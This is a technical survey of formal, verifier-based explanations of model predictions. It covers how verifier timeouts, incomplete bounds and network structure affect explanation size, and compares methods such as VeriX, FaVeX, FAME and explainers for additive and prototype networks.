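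Elsaleh and colleagues tested conflict reuse on abductive explanations, not robust ones, using 1,000 traffic sign images and a convolutional network from the VeriX+ line of work. Only 70 of the images produced conflicts that a later query could have used. For those 70, explanations averaged 844.2 features at the time limit with reuse and 848.5 without, a difference of half a percent. The sign networks listed for VeriX+ have only 20 ReLUs, which may be why there was so little to reuse.

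The paper reports larger gains on tasks other than explanation. Reuse made it 1.35 times faster to find the largest ε at which a prediction is robust, and 1.92 times faster to verify a spacecraft docking controller by splitting its input space into parts. For explanations, reuse mostly affected how quickly they shrank. Recording conflicts slowed the search slightly for about the first 20 seconds, after which the explanations shrank somewhat faster than without reuse.

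## What happens when the verifier cannot decide?

When a verifier cannot decide whether a feature is safe to free, the explainer keeps the feature fixed. The explanation is still sufficient but may contain features that the prediction doesn't need, so it can be long because of the verifier rather than the model.

Elsaleh and colleagues' explainer treats a timeout as if it were a counterexample. If it instead freed a feature after a timeout, any counterexample the verifier had not yet found would make the guarantee false.

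With the crude verifier from the first section, an explainer can return the whole input even when the network ignores all of it. The verifier cannot detect that two identical units cancel out, so the explainer keeps their input feature even though it has no effect on the output. If a network has 784 input features and each feeds only its own cancelling pair, the explainer keeps all 784. This list of features is identical to a whole-input explanation of a very sensitive model.

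Keeping an undecided feature fixed also means that later queries cover fewer inputs. The explainer may then free a feature that it would have had to keep if the verifier had shown that the undecided one could be freed. So the longer explanation doesn't always contain the one that a better verifier would have produced by testing the features in the same order.

### How many pixels a weaker verifier adds

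Wu and colleagues measured the effect by running VeriX once with a complete verifier and once with DeepPoly, an incomplete method that computes bounds without splitting the problem into cases. The networks had only 20 ReLUs, and the limits were again 5% for digits and 0.5% for traffic signs.

| Images and traversal order | Pixels, complete | Pixels, incomplete | Seconds, complete | Seconds, incomplete |
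|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, sensitivity | 180.6 | 330.8 | 174.8 | 106.1 |
| Digits, random | 294.2 | 467.4 | 157.5 | 100.2 |
| Signs, sensitivity | 357.0 | 385.2 | 853.9 | 858.4 |
| Signs, random | 383.5 | 400.2 | 814.2 | 816.4 |

With the sensitivity order, the average digit explanation grew by 150 pixels, or 83%, when an incomplete verifier replaced the complete one. The network, the order and the limit were the same in both runs, so the verifier accounts for the whole difference. The verifier also mattered more than the order, since a random order with the complete verifier gave smaller explanations than the sensitivity order with the incomplete one.

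The sign explanations grew by only 8%. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the smaller limit, which keeps the bounds tight enough to settle most queries without a search. The incomplete verifier also saved no time on the signs.

Bounds are worth using despite the larger explanations because they take little computation on big networks. Wu and colleagues ran the incomplete version on a digit network with 50,960 ReLUs and a sign network with 106,416. An explanation took about 31 minutes for a digit and nearly two and a half hours for a sign. They report no average explanation sizes for these networks, only a few examples, which they describe as larger than the minimal explanations of smaller networks.

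### Complete in theory

A complete verifier runs into the same problem once it has a time limit. If bounds alone don't settle a query, most modern verifiers split it into cases by whether particular ReLUs are on or off, and the number of cases can double with every split. In practice, users stop the search after one to five minutes, and the verifier returns "unknown". In their work on additive networks, Bassan and colleagues list timeouts and numerical tolerances among the limits of explanations that are supposed to be provably minimal.

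*Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that VeriX failed to produce explanations in most image tests when each hidden layer had only 200 units, although it did well on tabular medical data.

In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) tried a much larger network, with about 230,000 ReLUs, and gave the verifier 60 seconds per query. The explainer ran for hours on each image without finding a counterexample, so it included every pixel in those explanations only because the verifier had failed to decide.

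### Sorting features by what the verifier found

Their response was to change the definition. Their explainer, FaVeX, sorts the features into three groups:

- *Irrelevant* features, which the verifier has proved safe to free.
- *Counterexample* features, for which it has found an input with another class.
- *Unknown* features, for which it has found neither a proof nor a counterexample.

The explanation consists of the features for which the verifier found a counterexample and those it could not decide. If the verifier is complete and always finishes, no feature is left undecided, and the result is an ordinary robust minimal explanation.

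The usual algorithm fixes a feature when the verifier times out on it. FaVeX leaves these unknown features free in all later queries but still lists them in the explanation. De Palma and colleagues illustrate the difference on a small network trained on breast cancer data with nine features, using ε = 0.6.

| Feature | Fixed after a timeout | Left free after a timeout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | irrelevant | irrelevant |
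| 6 | counterexample | counterexample |
| 7 | timeout | unknown |
| 8 | irrelevant | counterexample |
| 9 | timeout | counterexample |

When the verifier times out on a feature, leaving that feature free makes counterexamples easier to find. Each timeout then enlarges the set of inputs to search, until an ordinary adversarial attack succeeds. If the explainer instead fixes every undecided feature, its queries stay near the limit of what the verifier can prove, and on a large network the predicted class may only change well beyond that limit.

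With feature 7 fixed, the verifier proved that feature 8 is irrelevant. When feature 7 was free, the verifier found a counterexample, so it added feature 8 to the explanation. De Palma and colleagues describe counterexample features as "clearly decisive" for the outcome, which seems too strong here, since feature 8 can flip the class only if feature 7 also changes.

If no allowed change to the irrelevant and unknown features together can flip the class, the counterexample features are a minimal explanation by themselves. Fixing them is enough, and each has a counterexample showing that it cannot be dropped. If some such change can flip the class, they are not sufficient. The verifier could not determine which case holds, so the guarantee applies only to the full list, which also includes the unknown features.

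In the three-feature model with the score 4a + 2b + c − 6.5, the input (1, 1, 1) and ε = 0.1, freeing a is safe, but the verifier might time out when the explainer tries a first. If the explainer then fixes a, it frees b and c and returns {a}, which happens to be minimal. If it leaves a free, then also freeing either b or c produces a counterexample, so FaVeX returns all three features, with a marked as unknown. The counterexample features {b, c} are a minimal explanation, but a user who reads them as the most important features would miss that fixing a alone is sufficient.

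A query that leaves an unknown feature free covers all the inputs of the query that timed out, and more. Proving it would also prove the earlier query, so FaVeX will probably free very few features after its first unknown one. It is therefore important to start with the features that are easiest to free.

### Reusing earlier searches

Like VeriX+, FaVeX starts with a binary search over batches of features, but to save time it gives each batch only a tenth of the normal time limit. It also stops using batches the first time it fails to free an individual feature, and tests the rest one at a time, because long runs of freeable features are unlikely after that.

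FaVeX also reuses the way the verifier split the previous query. If that search ended with, say, three cases defined by which ReLUs are on or off, the next search starts from those three cases. FaVeX keeps only the split and computes new bounds for each case, so it can safely reuse the split when a query grows to cover new inputs. The conflicts that Elsaleh and colleagues store are conclusions, which may not hold for the new inputs.

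FaVeX also reuses earlier results when it searches for counterexamples. The previous attack ended at an input close to changing class. FaVeX holds the other features at that input's values and varies only the newly freed feature, from 128 starting points at once. This covers a small but promising part of the allowed inputs.

De Palma and colleagues tested these ideas on networks with 20 and 100 ReLUs, using the ordinary definition and the same verifier for every method. Every method produced explanations of the same size. The table shows the average time per image in seconds.

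| ReLUs | Images | One at a time | Binary search | FaVeX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | digits | 182.6 | 65.2 | 21.2 |
| 20 | signs | 518.3 | 345.5 | 26.1 |
| 100 | digits | 243.4 | 146.5 | 48.2 |
| 100 | signs | 688.2 | 476.6 | 30.5 |
| 100 | small photos | 468.2 | 197.6 | 13.9 |

The paper's headline speed-ups of 13 and 16 times over binary search are for signs, while the gain for digits was about threefold. On the larger sign network, reusing the division into cases cut the time from 477 to 275 seconds, the narrow attack cut it to 55, and giving up on batches cut it to 30. Most of the improvement therefore came from finding counterexamples quickly rather than from faster proofs.

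### Results on 230,000 ReLUs

The large network came from research on certified training, a way of training networks so that a verifier can prove them robust. De Palma and colleagues compared the two definitions on it and on a smaller network of the same type, which has about 24,600 ReLUs. Each result is an average per image. The digit images have 784 pixels and the photos have 1,024.

| ReLUs | Images | Unknown features | Pixels in explanation | With a counterexample | Time |
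|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,600 | digits | fixed | 248 | 0 | 45 min |
| 24,600 | digits | left free | 255 | 160 | 10 min |
| 24,600 | photos | fixed | 461 | 0 | 2.5 h |
| 24,600 | photos | left free | 462 | 210 | 19 min |
| 230,000 | digits | fixed | 452 | 0 | 4.0 h |
| 230,000 | digits | left free | 457 | 207 | 1.2 h |
| 230,000 | photos | fixed | 731 | 0 | 7.1 h |
| 230,000 | photos | left free | 733 | 467 | 1.8 h |

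The new explanations are slightly longer, but they took between a quarter and a third of the time on the large network, and the user gets hundreds of counterexamples instead of none. The exact figures are not very reliable, because they are averages over only three images for the large network and ten for the smaller one. But the difference between zero and hundreds of counterexamples is too large to be due to chance.

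Not all the techniques carried over to the large network. Reusing the division into cases made almost no difference, probably because a split that helps one query rarely helps the next with so many ReLUs to choose from. Binary search was slower than testing pixels one at a time because most batches failed. With unknown features left free, FaVeX was 79% faster than the one-at-a-time method on digits but only 5% faster on photos.

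### Freeing many features from one set of bounds

A different approach accepts incomplete verification from the start and tries to get more out of it. Boumazouza and colleagues call their method FAME, for formal abstract minimal explanations. DeepPoly-style bounds contain more information than a yes or an "unknown", because they are linear functions of the input. For each rival class i, they limit how far the rival can get ahead of the predicted class c:

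$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) - f_c(\mathbf{x}) \leq \mathbf{W}^i \cdot \mathbf{x} + w^i \quad \text{for all } \mathbf{x} \in \Omega(\mathbf{v}).$$

Let bᵢ be the value of the right-hand side at the actual input, and let rᵢⱼ be the most that feature j can add to it within its limit. The explainer can then free a whole set A at once if

$$b_i + \sum_{j \in A} r_{ij} \leq 0 \quad \text{for every rival } i.$$

The arithmetic is the same as for a linear model. Because the sum includes all the effects together, it rules out sets of features that can be freed safely one at a time but not all at once.

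Choosing the largest possible A is a *knapsack problem*, which means packing as many items as possible without exceeding a budget. Each rival has a budget of −bᵢ, and each feature uses part of every budget. With one rival, the problem can be solved by sorting the features by how much of the budget they use. With several rivals it is NP-hard, so FAME uses a shortcut, repeatedly taking the feature whose largest share of any budget is smallest.

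In the paper's example, two rivals have budgets of 10 and 20.

| Feature | Cost against rival 1 | Cost against rival 2 | Largest share of a budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 40% |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 70% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 30% |

FAME frees feature 3, then feature 1. Together they use 5 of the first budget and 11 of the second. Feature 2 would raise the first total to 12, so FAME keeps it fixed. In tests on small networks, the shortcut came within nine pixels of an exact solver on average and was roughly ten times faster.

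### When loose bounds free nothing

If some bᵢ is above zero, even the empty set violates the condition, so the explainer cannot free any feature, including those the network ignores.

This can happen even when the network classifies the actual input correctly and by a clear margin. Suppose a rival's lead is max(0, x) − 0.4, where x may vary between −1 and 1. At the actual input, x is 0, so the true lead is −0.4. The tightest straight line that stays above max(0, x) on this range is (x + 1)/2, which equals 0.5 at x = 0. The bound on the lead there is therefore 0.1, which uses up the budget before the explainer has freed any features. If x may vary only between −0.2 and 0.2, the line becomes (x + 0.2)/2 and the bound drops to −0.3, which leaves room to free other features.

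The remedy is to compute the bounds over a smaller set of inputs. FAME lets any pixels change, but at most m at once, and then frees at most m of them. It then computes new bounds that let the freed pixels vary along with at most m others, and looks for another batch to free. It repeats this until no batch works, then tests the remaining pixels one at a time, still using bounds. FAME doesn't need a traversal order to choose the batches, but it uses one for the final tests.

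The result is minimal only relative to these bounds. To measure how far it is from truly minimal, Boumazouza and colleagues attacked the network to identify pixels that must stay, then passed the undecided pixels to VeriX+ with a complete verifier. They used networks from the VeriX+ work, again with 20 ReLUs each. The table gives the average number of pixels, with seconds in brackets.

| Network | VeriX+ | FAME, bounds only | FAME with exact check |
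|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280.2 (13.9) | 225.1 (8.8) | 224.4 (13.7) |
| Digits, convolutional | 159.8 (56.7) | 122.1 (5.6) | 113.5 (33.8) |
| Signs, fully connected | 313.4 (56.2) | 332.7 (5.3) | 332.7 (9.3) |
| Signs, convolutional | 338.3 (185.0) | 322.4 (7.4) | 322.4 (138.1) |

On three of the networks, FAME's bounds alone gave smaller explanations than VeriX+, even though only VeriX+ guarantees minimality. This is possible because FAME frees pixels in a different order. The paper says FAME's explanations are consistently smaller, but on the fully connected sign network they were 6% larger.

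The comparison also depends on which VeriX+ results are used as the baseline. The 2024 paper on VeriX+ reported averages of 180 and 101 pixels for its two digit-recognition networks at the same limit, well below the 280 and 160 given here and also below FAME's results. The evidence that FAME is faster is therefore more convincing than the evidence that its explanations are smaller.

### A residual network

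Boumazouza and colleagues also tried a residual network, in which some blocks add their input to their output. The network classifies the small color photos of CIFAR-10, and each of the 1,024 pixels counts as one feature. Free pixels could change by 2/255. VeriX+ with its complete verifier ran out of time or memory on this network.

A single round of FAME freed an average of 5.5 pixels, so the explanation was almost the whole image. Repeated rounds with smaller sets of inputs freed 476 pixels and took about 32 minutes per image on a data-center GPU. The network and the photos were the same in both cases, so about 470 pixels had been in the first explanation only because the first bounds were too loose.

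The supplement then gives 241 freed pixels for the full method, which adds the one-at-a-time tests at the end. Those tests can only free more pixels, so the two averages presumably cover different images, but the paper doesn't explain this. The explanation contains 548 or 783 pixels, depending on which average applies. The exact check was infeasible, so nobody knows how many of those pixels are necessary for the prediction.

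### Is a long, sorted list still an explanation?

De Palma and colleagues argue that sorting makes an explanation informative even when it is too long to read. In one of their examples, the ordinary explanation of a handwritten digit covers much of the image and gives little insight, whereas the counterexample pixels cover a small area and suggest how the digit could turn into another one. This information is useful and was missing from the unsorted list.

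On the large network, an average of 207 pixels of a digit and 467 pixels of a photo had counterexamples. Those 467 pixels are nearly half the photo, and they are no easier to read than many of the explanations the method was supposed to improve.

The sorting also depends on choices unrelated to the prediction. On digits, binary search without FaVeX's narrow attack found 148 counterexample pixels, compared with 207 for FaVeX. On photos, the number ranged from 467 to 729 when only the traversal order changed. Pixels tried late are more likely to get a counterexample because by then more unknown pixels can vary too. The groups describe what a particular search found, so they don't rank pixels by importance.

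Fixing every feature in the sorted list guarantees that the prediction stays the same. The features with counterexamples suggest where to look, and the counterexamples are actual inputs that a reader can examine. But fixing only those features guarantees nothing until someone settles the ones the verifier could not decide.

### A sensitive model or a weak verifier?

Neither the length of an explanation nor the effect of reducing ε shows which of the two causes is responsible. A smaller ε makes the model's prediction less likely to flip and also tightens the bounds, so the explanation shrinks in either case.

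A counterexample is better evidence that a kept feature is needed than the verifier's failure to decide. If the counterexample changes only that feature and features the verifier has proved irrelevant, the kept feature is needed as long as those others stay free, and a reader can confirm this by running the network once on the counterexample. Counterexamples from FaVeX need one more check, because they may also change unknown features. If a kept feature has no counterexample, we know only that the search did not finish. The ordinary explanations of the 230,000-ReLU network, with 452 and 731 pixels, have no counterexamples, so they give no information about how sensitive that network is.

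The new explanations give some evidence of sensitivity. The photo network was trained to withstand changes of 2/255, but the test allowed 16/255, so we would expect the network to be sensitive at that limit, and the 467 counterexamples are consistent with this. For digits, the test limit was 0.25, only slightly above the 0.2 used in training, and more than half of the kept pixels remained unknown.

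FAME's exact check suggests that most undecided features can't be freed, at least for tiny networks. After the attacks, an average of 44, 104, 12 and 220 pixels per image remained undecided on the four networks. The exact verifier could free about nine of the 104 and fewer than one on each of the other networks. This fits poorly with VeriX's test, where similar bounds on a similar digit network left the explanation 150 pixels longer than the exact one. The tests choose the pixels to free differently, but it isn't clear that this explains so large a gap.

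More computation can also help show whether a feature was kept because it is needed or because the verifier could not decide. If an explanation shrinks when the verifier gets more time or better bounds, the removed features were never needed. The new run should start from the old explanation and only try to free more features, since a fresh run may end with an unrelated set. Bassan and colleagues' abstraction method works this way, so each explanation from a more detailed network is a subset of the one before.

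Finally, some features may be in the explanation because the explainer never tested them. Elsaleh and colleagues stop after a fixed total time and return the smallest sufficient set found so far. This set can include features with counterexamples, features whose queries timed out and features that were never tested. If a paper reports the number of features in each group, along with the time limits, readers can judge how much of the explanation's length is due to the model.

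## Which models can formal explainers handle?

Formal explainers can quickly find a minimal explanation for decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers and monotone classifiers, and usually for random forests and boosted trees. They can do so for neural networks only if the network is small or has a structure that splits the problem into parts. On larger networks, they can still prove that a set of features is sufficient, but not that every feature in it is necessary.

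### Models that take polynomial time

A decision tree tests one feature at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the class. To check whether a feature can be free, the explainer looks for a leaf of a different class whose path agrees with the values of all the features still fixed. If none exists, the feature can be free. The time for one check grows only with the size of the tree.

Suppose a tree tests a first and then b, and predicts "yes" in both branches when b = 1. For an input with a = 1 and b = 1, the path to the leaf mentions both features, but every "no" leaf requires b = 0, so {b} is sufficient. People often read the path itself as the explanation. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev report that, with leading tree-learning programs, often more than 80% of a tree's paths contain features that an explanation could leave out. (Finding a minimum explanation of a tree is still NP-hard.)

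A naive Bayes classifier treats the features as independent within each class. The log-odds between two classes are then a sum with one term per feature, so the explainer can set each free feature to its own worst value and add up the effects, as with a linear model. The explainer can also list explanations with polynomial delay between them, although the full list may be exponentially long.

In a monotone classifier, raising a feature never lowers the predicted class. To check whether a set of fixed features guarantees the prediction, the explainer runs the model twice, once with all the free features at their lowest values and once with all of them at their highest. If both runs give the same class, every input in between gets that class too. The check needs no access to the model's internals, so it would also work on a neural network that is guaranteed to be monotone.

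### Hard in theory, often quick in practice

A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees. Each tree is easy to analyze alone, but the trees share features, so a value that makes one tree vote against the prediction can make another vote for it. Deciding whether a set of features is an abductive explanation of a forest's prediction is complete for Dᵖ, the class of problems that combine an NP question with a coNP question. The coNP part is proving that the set is sufficient for the prediction, and the NP part is finding, for each feature in the set, a counterexample showing that the set is no longer sufficient without it.

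Solvers still do well on forests. A tree only checks which side of a threshold each value falls on, so the explainer can describe a forest with majority voting entirely in true/false variables and use a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev report that this was faster than Anchors, a method that offers no guarantee, even on large forests.

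Boosted trees add up numeric scores instead of votes. According to Marques-Silva, explainers first handled them with SMT solvers and later with MaxSAT solvers, which look for the assignment with the highest total weight. The explainer can use MaxSAT to find the input that most favors a rival class. If the rival still scores lower on that input, there is no counterexample.

### Binarized and ReLU networks

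In a binarized neural network, weights and unit outputs take only two values. A unit switches on when enough of its inputs match its weights. A SAT solver can handle this counting rule without real-number arithmetic. *Eliminating The Impossible* explained such networks, as well as boosted trees and rule lists. The worst case remains hard, because a single unit can represent a clause such as "p or q or not r", and a network of them can represent a 3SAT formula.

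ReLU networks pass continuous values from block to block, so thresholds on the input do not completely describe them. Each query is NP-hard in the worst case, and explaining an image takes hundreds of queries.

Checking whether the prediction can change to one chosen class, rather than to any other class, takes fewer queries. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) focuses on one class because some mistakes matter more than others. For example, mistaking a stop sign for a 60 km/h sign is far more dangerous than mistaking it for a "no passing" sign. The paper's method, ViTaX, ranks the pixels by how strongly they push the prediction toward the chosen class. It then uses binary search to find how many pixels from the top of the ranking can change by ε together without that class overtaking the predicted one. For 784 pixels,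 this takes about ten queries.

ViTaX's explanations list the pixels that can safely change, not the ones to hold fixed. The guarantee also covers only the chosen rival class, so fixing the remaining pixels does not guarantee the prediction. A stop sign could still be classified as a third kind of sign.

### Additive networks with interactions

A neural additive model gives each feature its own small network and adds up their outputs. Because no feature changes another's effect, an explainer can find the most that each feature could lower the score for the prediction, then let features vary, starting with the smallest drop, until the margin would be used up. This gives a minimum explanation, and the number of verifier queries grows only linearly with the number of features. But the model cannot represent interactions between features, such as a drug being dangerous only for older patients.

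Refaeli and colleagues extended the approach to additive models whose component networks can read several features at once:

$$F(\mathbf{x}) = b + \sum_{T} f_T(\mathbf{x}_T),$$

where each T is a set of features that one component reads, and the sign of F determines the class.

Finding a minimum explanation for these models is provably as hard as for general ReLU networks, even if no component reads more than a fixed small number of features. The proof starts from a formula such as "(p and q) or (q and not r)". Each bracket gets a component that outputs 1 when the bracket is true and 0 otherwise, and b is set to −½. The score is then positive exactly when the formula is true, so finding minimum explanations for these models would also solve a known hard problem about such formulas.

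The problem becomes tractable again if the interactions are sparse. Link two features whenever some component reads both, and treat each connected group as one larger component. Different groups share no features, so their worst cases simply add up. If Δ_ℓ is the largest drop that group ℓ can cause with its free features, a set is sufficient when

$$\sum_{\ell} \Delta_\ell \leq |F(\mathbf{v})|.$$

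The explainer needs this drop for every choice of free features within a group. A group of four features has 15 non-empty choices, but a group of 20 has more than a million. Groups can be large even if each component reads only two features, because components that share a feature belong to the same group. For example, components that read features 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 3 and 4 form a single group of four.

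A verifier supplies upper and lower bounds on each drop. A MILP solver then searches for the smallest explanation twice, once assuming the largest possible drops and once the smallest. If both explanations have the same size, the one found assuming the largest drops is a minimum. Otherwise, the verifier narrows the bounds and the solver runs again.

For models with many overlapping components, Refaeli and colleagues use a stricter condition called strong sufficiency, which allows a shared free feature to take a different value in each component. Suppose one component outputs −2 when x₂ = 0 and 3 when x₂ = 1, while another outputs 3 and −2. The true total is always 1, so x₂ can be left free. Under the stricter condition, both components can output −2, for a total of −4, so the explainer must fix x₂. The resulting explanation is always sufficient, but it may not be the smallest.

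The tests used nine tabular datasets with 8 to 30 features and ε = 0.1. For five of them, the table compares the method for sparse models with the deletion algorithm, which tried to delete the least sensitive features first.

| Dataset | Features | Share in minimum explanation | Share with deletion | Seconds, minimum | Seconds, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC (credit) | 22 | 21.1% | 62.3% | 710 | 3,216 |
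| German Credit | 20 | 31.3% | 54.8% | 216 | 1,620 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 13 | 19.7% | 23.7% | 40 | 168 |
| Adult (income) | 14 | 19.5% | 23.7% | 867 | 1,090 |
| California Housing | 8 | 15.7% | 15.8% | 50 | 10 |

The new method gave the shortest explanations on all nine datasets. The gaps were largest where deletion took close to an hour on average, so unfinished runs probably account for part of them. On California Housing, where deletion took ten seconds, the sizes were almost the same. The paper says the method was slower only on that dataset, but its table shows it was also slower than this deletion order on a diabetes dataset, at 69 seconds against 59.

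Under strong sufficiency, the method's explanations were the shortest on only four of the nine datasets, but it was the fastest on eight. On Adult, its explanations were about as long as those from VeriX+, but its median time was 18 seconds, compared with VeriX+'s 332.

According to the abstract, these models are much more accurate than additive models without interactions. In the direct comparison, adding interactions between pairs of features raised accuracy from 86.2% to 88.9% on California Housing and from 66.5% to 67.4% on COMPAS, and made no difference on heart disease. More complex interactions soon made the method too slow. On a bike rental dataset, it finished within an hour for only 1,096 of 3,450 inputs when components could use four features and groups could contain six.

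One test by Refaeli and colleagues came close to computing abductive explanations of the original kind. For 61 heart disease patients, they let each continuous feature vary over its full range in the training data instead of by 0.1. The average explanation grew from 3.8 of the 13 features to about 8, but the method still finished for 60 of them. An explainer can therefore work without a small ε when the model has few features and the right structure.

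### Networks that compare images with examples

A prototype-based network classifies an image by comparing its patches with *prototypes*, which are typical patches from the training images. Its encoder, an ordinary image network, turns each patch into a list of numbers. The full network then measures how close each patch is to each prototype and adds up these similarities to score each class. ProtoPNet, the original design, explains a prediction by showing the prototypes that match most strongly.

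*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) shows that these explanations may not be sufficient. In its example, a network with five prototypes distinguishes two species of penguin. It matches a royal penguin's beak with a strength of 8 and scores the image 115 for royal and 47 for emperor. Another image could have the same beak match but match the emperor's features more strongly, and score 137 for emperor.

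If the explanation includes only the strongest match, which has a strength of 8, the others can still be as high as 8. Adding the second strongest, a yellow neck patch with a strength of 3, limits the remaining three to at most 3. In the worst case, royal then scores 95 and emperor scores 81, so two prototypes are sufficient.

The explainer can also use distances. If a patch is at distance 1 from prototype A, and A is at distance 5 from prototype B, the patch must be between 4 and 6 from B. Knowing one patch–prototype distance therefore limits many others, and the explainer can compute these limits with arithmetic instead of a solver. It adds patch–prototype pairs to the explanation until the class is certain, then tries to remove each one.

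The table gives average sizes for five of the seven datasets. The networks started with ten prototypes per class, which determines the number of possible pairs.

| Images | Possible pairs | Pairs, correct predictions | Pairs, wrong predictions | Prototypes, strongest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 6.6 | 19.4 | 41 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 277 | 394 | 897 |
| Pet breeds | 18,130 | 749 | 18,130 | 78 |
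| Car models | 96,040 | 992 | 31,634 | 25 |
| Bird species | 98,000 | 671 | 98,000 | 239 |

For pets and birds, the average for wrong predictions equals the maximum, so every wrong prediction in the sample needed every pair. Needing every pair is the counterpart of a whole-input explanation, and it fits Wu and colleagues' finding that wrong predictions have longer explanations. The paper reports the same result for flowers, but the average it gives for them, 974 pairs, is far below the maximum. Soria and colleagues conclude that these networks are harder to interpret than their designers claimed.

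The size of an explanation depends heavily on the network's design. Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026) extended the method to other prototype networks in *Beyond $L_2$*. On bird images, explanations that list the strongest matches averaged 314 prototypes for ProtoPNet, 58 for TesNet and 18 for PIP-Net. Each took about one or two seconds to compute. PIP-Net's match scores for each patch must add up to 1, so a strong match to one prototype limits the scores of the others, and most of its prototypes count toward only a few classes. PIP-Net was also about as accurate as ProtoPNet, at 82.7% against 83.9%. Explanations made of patch–prototype pairs were less practical, and those for TesNet ran out of time on the bird images.

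These methods can handle large encoders because their proofs start from the encoder's output and don't analyze the encoder itself. A proof therefore covers every image whose patches have the stated matches, but it doesn't show which pixels produce those matches or how easily a small change to the image would alter them. The explanations are also minimal only relative to the distance bounds, much like FAME's.

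### Neural networks explained so far

The table lists the main tests on neural networks. The last column states whether the method proved that no feature could be left out.

| Work | Network | Features | Allowed change | Minimality proved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignatiev and colleagues, 2019 | one hidden layer, 10–20 ReLUs | 9–784 | any value | yes |
| La Malfa and colleagues, 2021 | 3–6 layers, up to about 20,000 parameters | up to 100 words | small ball or box around each word | yes, minimum |
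| Wu and colleagues (VeriX), 2022 | 20–60 ReLUs | 784–1,458 pixels | 0.5–5% | yes |
| Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023 | six hidden layers, 300 ReLUs | 5 | 0.05 or 0.1 | yes |
| Wu and colleagues (VeriX+), 2024 | 20 ReLUs | 784–1,024 pixels | 1–5% | yes |
| Bassan and colleagues, 2025 | seven hidden layers, 1,400 sigmoid units | 784 pixels | 0.01 | only if the verifier settles every query |
| Soria and colleagues, 2025 | prototype network, encoder not analyzed | up to 98,000 pairs | anything that fits the stated matches | only relative to bounds |
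| Boumazouza and colleagues, 2026 | residual network | 1,024 pixels | 2/255 | no |
| De Palma and colleagues, 2026 | about 230,000 ReLUs | 784–1,024 pixels | 0.25 or 16/255 | no |
| Refaeli and colleagues, 2026 | additive network, 160 ReLUs per component | 8–30 | 0.1 | yes, minimum (under strong sufficiency if not sparse) |

### Why parameter count is a poor measure

Weights alone add little difficulty, because a weighted sum is linear and solvers handle linear constraints easily. A digit classifier with 784 pixels and 20 hidden units has more than 15,000 weights. Doubling the image's width and height would raise that to more than 60,000, but the network would still have only 20 ReLUs. The solver would therefore have about the same number of cases to consider in each query, though the explainer would need four times as many queries.

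The number of ReLUs is more informative, but a ReLU makes a query harder only if it can switch on or off within the allowed changes. If a unit's weighted sum is s at the actual input, and each free input with weight aⱼ can change by ε, the sum stays between

$$s - \varepsilon \sum_j |a_j| \quad \text{and} \quad s + \varepsilon \sum_j |a_j|.$$

Suppose a unit's weighted sum s is 0.5 and its absolute weights add up to 10. With ε = 0.01, the sum stays between 0.4 and 0.6, so the unit is always on and the solver can treat it as linear. With ε = 0.1, the sum can fall to −0.5, so the solver has to consider both the on and off cases. A network that is easy to explain at a small ε can therefore be far too hard to explain at a larger one.

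Robust training also helps, because it widens margins and tends to leave fewer ReLUs that can switch within the allowed changes. The 230,000-ReLU network came from research on this kind of training, so an ordinary network of the same size could be much harder to explain.

The way the units are connected can matter more than any of these numbers. Refaeli and colleagues' largest model takes 30 features as input and has 465 components, one for each feature and each pair of features. With the default layers of 64, 64 and 32 units, each component has 160 ReLUs, so the whole model has about 74,000. But each verifier query involves only one component. In VeriX's tests, explaining a digit took about 30 times as long for a convolutional network with 20 ReLUs as for a fully connected one with the same number.

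### Is it still true that explainers handle only simple models?

In 2022, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev placed neural networks among the models that explainers could not handle efficiently. This was accurate at the time, as the published exact explanations covered digit networks with 20 ReLUs and the small text networks of La Malfa and colleagues. In 2024, Marques-Silva still described medium and large networks as a challenge, but wrote that explanations with a limit on distance had brought a significant improvement.

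The size of network that formal explainers can handle now depends on the guarantee required. An explainer can produce a provably sufficient set for an image network with 230,000 ReLUs, more than 10,000 times as many as in 2019. Among the ReLU image networks in the table, the largest with proved minimality has 60 ReLUs, three times as many as in 2019. Formal explainers are therefore still mostly limited to toy networks if the sufficient set must also be proved minimal.

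### Transformers and language models

Language models in use are transformers with billions of parameters that read thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. La Malfa and colleagues' networks had at most about 20,000 parameters and read 100 words. Bassan and colleagues trained the much larger BERT to explain itself, but its explanations come without a proof. A search of preprints from June 2025 onward found no explainer that computes abductive explanations for a language model, though one search is not enough to show that none exists.

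The search did find proofs about small parts of transformers. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) studies *circuits*, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task. A solver checks, for instance, whether a circuit makes the same decisions as a simple program on every input in a stated domain, or whether its decision stays the same under every change of up to ε at some point inside the network. The paper explicitly doesn't aim to verify whole language models. It builds circuits that a solver can check because attempts to extract such circuits from trained models failed.

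One obstacle is attention, the step in which a transformer computes how much each token influences the others. Attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, then applies a softmax. This is not piecewise linear, so the exact MILP encoding of ReLU networks does not cover it, and approximate bounds get looser with each layer. A free token can also change how strongly the fixed tokens influence each other, because the softmax divides a constant total among all the tokens.

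Tokens are also discrete. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, two free positions allow 2.5 billion combinations. A continuous region around the embeddings can cover all these combinations, but the explainer may then fix a token unnecessarily, as with the sentiment networks.

Long answers raise a more basic problem, because it is unclear what counts as the same prediction. If every token of the answer must stay the same, the condition for whole-input explanations implies that the explanation must contain every word of the prompt that can change even one token. For an answer of several hundred tokens, that could easily be the whole prompt. An explanation could instead guarantee only a property of the answer, such as whether the model refuses a request, but then the verifier also needs an exact definition of a refusal that it can check on every possible answer.
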